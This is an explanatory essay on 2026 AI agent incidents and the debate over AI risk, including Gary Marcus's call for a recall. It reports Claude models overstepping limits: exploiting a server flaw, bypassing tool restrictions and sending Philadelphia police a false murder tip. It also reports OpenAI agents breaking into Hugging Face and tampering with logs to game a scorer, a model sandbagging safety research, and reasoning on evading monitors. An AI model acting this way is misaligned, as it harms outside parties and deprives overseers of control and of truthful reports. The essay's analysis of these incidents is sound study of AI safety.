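On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed accidents from its own tests and internal work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

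In the best-known case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the police tip form, claiming to remember "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

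*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. They criticized the delay, according to *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026). The spam label helped limit the damage, but it was the police website's safeguard, not Anthropic's.

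The false tip is close to what Marcus meant by mediocre AI. The agent had access to the whole web and a gap in its instructions, and it did not recognise that it shouldn't use a murder inquiry to practise filling in forms. Other cases fit his description less well. Anthropic attributed most of them to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop. Doing so can take skill, as when an agent finds a flaw in a server. The agent was unreliable because its user could not count on it to stay within limits, and greater ability might make that problem worse.

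Two weeks before the disclosure, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. Her sources said that most were not known to have caused any real-world harm. The count includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave, so it is a poor measure of the number of accidents.

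The count also isn't given as a share of total runs. Mills notes that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage can produce a large total. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its testing environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escape was the only way to solve the task. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

An accident rate can also mislead, depending on which runs it counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put the models online. Anthropic found three of the incidents among roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached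 the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which put the rate at about one in 120 million. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little opportunity to do this kind of harm. The first rate is a better guide to the danger of that kind of test, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary product causes an accident.

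Marcus replied to the Axios report by asking about the incidents not covered by Mills's "most". The question is reasonable because the public doesn't know how many incidents caused harm, and even 1% of 20,000 would be 200. In *LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones*, Marcus had predicted that easily manipulated agents "are going to cause massive harm", but the known harm is mostly small, such as a false tip labeled as spam.

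### How much safeguards can prevent

People also delete databases, follow bad advice and fall for fraudulent emails. An agent that causes one accident a year may be safer than an employee who causes two. To find out whether agents are safer than people, researchers would have to compare the number and severity of accidents each causes when doing the same work with the same access. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 don't provide that comparison.

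Agents' mistakes may still be harder to contain than people's, because millions of users can share one model and its weaknesses. A fraudster who wants to deceive a thousand clerks has to find a story that works on a thousand different people. The same attack can also work on different companies' models. In the 2025 competition, a single attack template, with only the harmful request changed, worked on 58% of the target behaviours for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

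Ordinary security measures can prevent much of the damage. Hamiel advises against using language models where safety is critical, and recommends restricting what they can reach and trapping suspicious inputs and outputs. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends running agents in containers, which isolate them from the rest of the computer, and dividing work into small steps that a person reviews. It also draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta" to warn that an agent becomes especially dangerous when it can read sensitive data, reads material from strangers and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions makes data theft much harder. For instance, an agent researching a problem on the public web doesn't need the company's passwords.

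These measures work better against some accidents than others. A backup can undo a deletion, as it did for Lemkin, but it can't recall a leaked medical record or a message to the police. Running an agent in a container protects the rest of the computer, but the agent can still leak any passwords stored in the container. Restrictions also remove much of a general assistant's appeal. An agent that handles someone's email has to read messages from strangers, see private correspondence and send replies, so it needs all three parts of the trifecta. Marcus and Hamiel doubted that many developers would accept the inconvenience of tighter limits, and they compared the standard advice to telling people in a rich part of Paris to lock their doors.

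### Marcus's call for a recall

Marcus's warnings became more urgent during 2026. On 1 February, the month Yue nearly lost her inbox, he called OpenClaw "a disaster waiting to happen". In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, published on 26 September after the Axios report, he asked for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. He argued that companies had continued despite foreseeable problems because agents use far more computing than chatbots and so bring in more revenue. On 10 October, the day after Anthropic's disclosure, he wrote that companies should take agents off the market until they could fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes".

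A recall would not address many of the disclosed incidents, because they happened in the companies' own tests. Anthropic responded to those by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). A recall also could not easily reach OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own machines. It would most help customers of commercial agents, who have the same kinds of models connected to their own accounts.

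The comparison with brakes also works only if a repair exists. A carmaker can replace a faulty part and return the car, but nobody yet knows how to make a language model reliably ignore instructions from strangers. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." A recall until agents are secure could therefore last for years. Marcus might accept that, since he doubts that language models are the right foundation. But he did not define "general-purpose" precisely, and a ban on open-ended agents with internet access could include Claude Code, which he had praised in April.

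In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Marcus suggested industry standards that change over time, as in finance, where departing from best practice is a violation. Such standards could require separate test databases, permissions limited to the task, and a stop control that works even if the agent does not follow instructions. Companies could adopt all three without waiting for a better kind of model.

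## Do doubts about capability weaken the case for serious risk?

Marcus wants companies to recall agents because they are unreliable, but other people find the same unreliability reassuring. The technology journalist Casey Newton criticised this attitude in December 2024, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and put himself in the second group. He complained that skeptics look only at what AI does worst, while its developers keep improving the best it can do. Marcus, for instance, had published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered badly, and by 2023 GPT-4 could answer all of them.

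In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the choice between doubting AI's capability and taking its risks seriously a "false dichotomy". He argued that a stupid AI can still churn out propaganda, and that an army can still choose targets with an AI that makes things up. Marcus was fairly sure that language models had reached diminishing returns, but he wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong would be reason to prepare immediately, partly because global treaties tend to take a decade. He also told Newton that new models often learn the published example prompts and then fail on slight variations of them.

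Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but complained that Marcus's arguments lend academic weight to people who do. Willison (2024) linked to a response by Benjamin Riley, who thought two camps were far too few and proposed at least nine groups of skeptics. Benchmark results since then confirm Newton's point that lists of AI's failures go out of date quickly, but a system can still be both overrated and dangerous, as Marcus argued.

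### The argument from incompetence

People who find unreliability reassuring rarely spell out their reasoning, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Agents usually fail at long tasks.
2. To cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or the collapse of a country's power supply, an agent would have to act competently for a long time.
3. Therefore agents cannot cause a catastrophe yet.

The claim that agents usually fail at long tasks still holds for much office work. It is weaker for tasks that a computer can check, where agents have improved fastest. Breaking into a computer system is one of these tasks, because an agent can tell whether an attempt worked and try something else if it didn't. Agents that usually fail also succeed sometimes, which matters a great deal when a company runs thousands of copies of an agent.

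The claim that a catastrophe requires long, competent action fits some scenarios better than others. An agent trying to take control of a country would need to plan for months and hide what it was doing, but one that already had access to a power company's controls might do great damage with one wrong command. People can also supply the competence, so that the AI only has to cause confusion. Marcus described such a case to the Taipei Times (2023), in which someone uses AI to manipulate financial markets, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the dispute escalates, possibly to nuclear war.

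Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would apply only to today's agents. METR's time horizons have been doubling every four to seven months, and tasks far too long for agents now may be within their reach in two years, so someone who accepts the argument still has a reason to prepare.

### Why attackers can tolerate failure

A person who uses an agent for work needs a particular task to succeed, and an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will finish the task only about 36% of the time. An attacker can keep trying, as in the Gray Swan competition. With a 1% chance of success on each independent try, an attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. An agent with a 1% success rate would be useless as an employee, but an attacker loses little from each failure and may not care which of many targets is compromised.

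Attackers were already launching attacks in bulk before agents became good at hacking. Newton quoted Amazon's chief security officer, CJ Moses, as saying that the company was seeing about 750 million attempted attacks a day in late 2024, up from about 100 million six or seven months earlier. Moses was discussing attackers' use of generative AI, but these figures alone don't show how much of the increase AI caused.

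The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that nobody stops the attacker. If a system has no flaw that the agent can find, 300 tries are no better than one. And even if each try has a 1% chance of success, each failure might lead the defender to notice and shut the attacker out for good, so the attacker's chance of ever getting in depends heavily on how alert the defender is.

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Chance that the attacker ever succeeds |
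|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 9% |

Unreliability protects people when one detected mistake ends an agent's attempt to cause harm. The clearest case is a long covert plan. If it has 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of exposing it, it stays secret to the end only about 13% of the time. Running the plan on many copies of the agent may not help, because a company that catches one copy is likely to investigate the rest. This is the best version of the skeptical argument, and it applies to the scenario that worries people most, in which an AI system secretly works to escape human control. However, the argument holds only if someone is monitoring the agent and acts on what they see.

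### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no one had told them to. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, to decide what safeguards they needed. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

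*The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from an independent investigation by two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that the number of attackers was accurate (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

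The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company.

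OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents.

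OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour. The agents looked for ways to cheat, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Repeated attempts had not produced honest solutions to those tasks, so the agents looked for other ways to pass.

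METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face to trick the automated scorer, not to get the answers. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce passing answers, but they expected the scorer to notice that they had cheated. Greenblatt (2026), who led the investigation for Redwood along with two METR researchers, summarised that the agents spent several days trying to trick the scorer, including by attempting to tamper with logs. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check that worried the agents, so the attack did not improve their scores.

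### Strong agents or weak supervision?

One reading of the incident is that agents have become very capable. They found security flaws that nobody had known about and divided the work among themselves. When the agent that had started the message board was running out of computing budget, it passed its work to a successor with more. This bears on the claim that only long, competent action could cause a catastrophe, because no single agent had to stay competent for six days when others could pick up what it had found. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

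The other reading is that OpenAI was not paying attention. It ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses in its products and had not switched on its systems for monitoring the agents' written reasoning. A team noticed the message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' heavy use of a shared system knocked it offline. Security staff rebuilt the system, which wiped the message board, and testing resumed. The agents had made the kind of mistake that ought to end a covert plan, but they were able to start again within days.

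In a PBS interview that Brangham and Norris published on 31 August, Marcus said the systems were getting "stronger and more powerful", partly because developers had added loops that make them retry until they get something right. But he also said they were "not actually that smart", and argued that a developer can't just tell an agent not to steal credentials and expect it to understand. The lack of oversight alarmed him most. One agent had written that its attack was "arguably unauthorized", and a basic monitor would have caught that.

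OpenAI's own tests support his point about supervision. When it ran the same kind of evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI now knows what behaviour to look for. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs so many agents. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, seven would have remained, and any one of them could have shared what it found.

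The agents' reasoning fits less well with Marcus's view that they don't understand such rules. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Another paused because it had no permission to harm a real company, then carried on when a fellow agent posted the word "GO". It's unclear how much that agent understood, but it stated the rule correctly before breaking it.

Axios reported that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. OpenAI's lapses therefore can't explain every such case, though Anthropic and Meta may have had similar lapses.

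The two readings of the Hugging Face incident are compatible. Agents from 2024, left just as unsupervised, would mostly have failed the test and stopped there, and the 2026 agents would probably have done far less damage under close supervision. The attackers were still mediocre in some ways. They got in each other's way, trusted strangers and spent days trying to beat a check that didn't exist, but an attack can do real damage even when the reason for it is a mistake.

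### Is extinction a separate question?

The incident was serious, but it was a long way from a loss of human control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems are not capable of causing such a loss, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios wrote that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The Hugging Face agents gained access to real systems and tried to hide some of what they did. They showed much less ability to plan over long periods, since the attack lasted six days and its purpose was to pass a test.

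Marcus has consistently distinguished extinction from other serious harm. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He told the Taipei Times that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough. He was more worried that companies were building systems they could not control well.

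Marcus has since raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI. In July 2025, *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* put it at "maybe 3%", though two months earlier he had thought extinction vanishingly unlikely. He raised it because of Elon Musk, whose company xAI could not stop its chatbot Grok from praising Hitler. Marcus imagined a powerful, reckless person spreading AI that was "not necessarily very smart" through robots, governments and weapons without being able to control it. This is an extreme version of his argument about mediocre AI. He said 3% was lower than most people in the industry would give, but a 3% chance of losing eight billion people still means 240 million expected deaths.

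The argument became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes much higher. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. These numbers are personal judgements that can't be checked against past cases.

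Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the claim that AI would cause human extinction by 2030. He did not believe that machines were trying to take over, or would be soon. He accepted that superintelligence would presumably arrive eventually, but complained that nobody had convincingly explained how it would kill every last person. One answer is that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. That answer is fair if the machine is much more capable than people and is trying to win, but both assumptions are in dispute.

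In the same essay, Marcus argued that a decade of warnings about extinction had mainly made the AI companies richer, because investors take the warnings as a sign that the technology is powerful. He offered little evidence for this, and the companies' fast-growing revenue also gave investors a reason to invest. Marcus was still worried about nearer dangers. In early October he warned that AI would cost lives and that companies could not be left to regulate themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

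### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead doubt that AI will change society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. They expect it to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system, for example, still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

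Their argument therefore doesn't depend on agents being bad at their work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They added that anyone who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. Kapoor also co-wrote the Princeton study of agent reliability, but the two projects are separate, and a perfectly reliable agent would still face slow organisations.

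Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They wrote that they take seriously both AI's potential to transform society and the bottlenecks that slow that transformation. They contrasted this with the belief that superintelligence will remove all such bottlenecks. They see alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as one defence among many. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

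People who expect loss of control would answer that bottlenecks such as contracts, budgets and training slow down customers more than they slow down an agent that ignores the rules. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need the company to adopt OpenAI's research model first. This is a good objection to relying on slow adoption for protection against attacks, but a weaker one to the view as a whole, because Kapoor and his colleagues don't rely on slow adoption alone, and a resilient company would recover sooner from such a break-in.

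Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, was among those who saw the incident as a sign of worse to come. Writing in a personal capacity on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Whether she is right depends partly on whether future agents improve at hiding such activity faster than companies improve at spotting it.

### Different diagnoses, different remedies

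Marcus wants the government to impose a recall. He dismissed the Trump administration's request for more disclosure, comparing it to asking criminals to file monthly reports on their crimes. A recall makes sense if the main problem is that companies are selling a defective product, but it would not have covered the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

If the main problem is careless supervision, companies need rules for how they test and monitor agents, and penalties for breaking them. Marcus called on PBS for criminal liability when a company ignores best practice and causes harm. OpenAI has already tightened its own rules. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A binding standard could require every company to do the same.

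Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works best for harms that a court can trace and a company can pay for. It would do little about a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and nothing about extinction. Monitoring has limits too. It worked well in OpenAI's reconstruction because the agents wrote down what they were doing, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra quietly doing worse work on safety research.

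If agents are becoming capable faster than anyone can learn to supervise them, the remedy is to slow development until supervision catches up. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, while it tested its safeguards. But a company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to catch up, and OpenAI itself expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. Marcus supported a general pause in 2023 and has called for a global treaty, even though he thinks the people most worried about extinction are wrong about how it would happen.

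Kapoor and his colleagues would put more effort into resilience, which doesn't require anyone to predict how capable agents will become. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better off whether the cause is a criminal, an unreliable agent or a very capable one.
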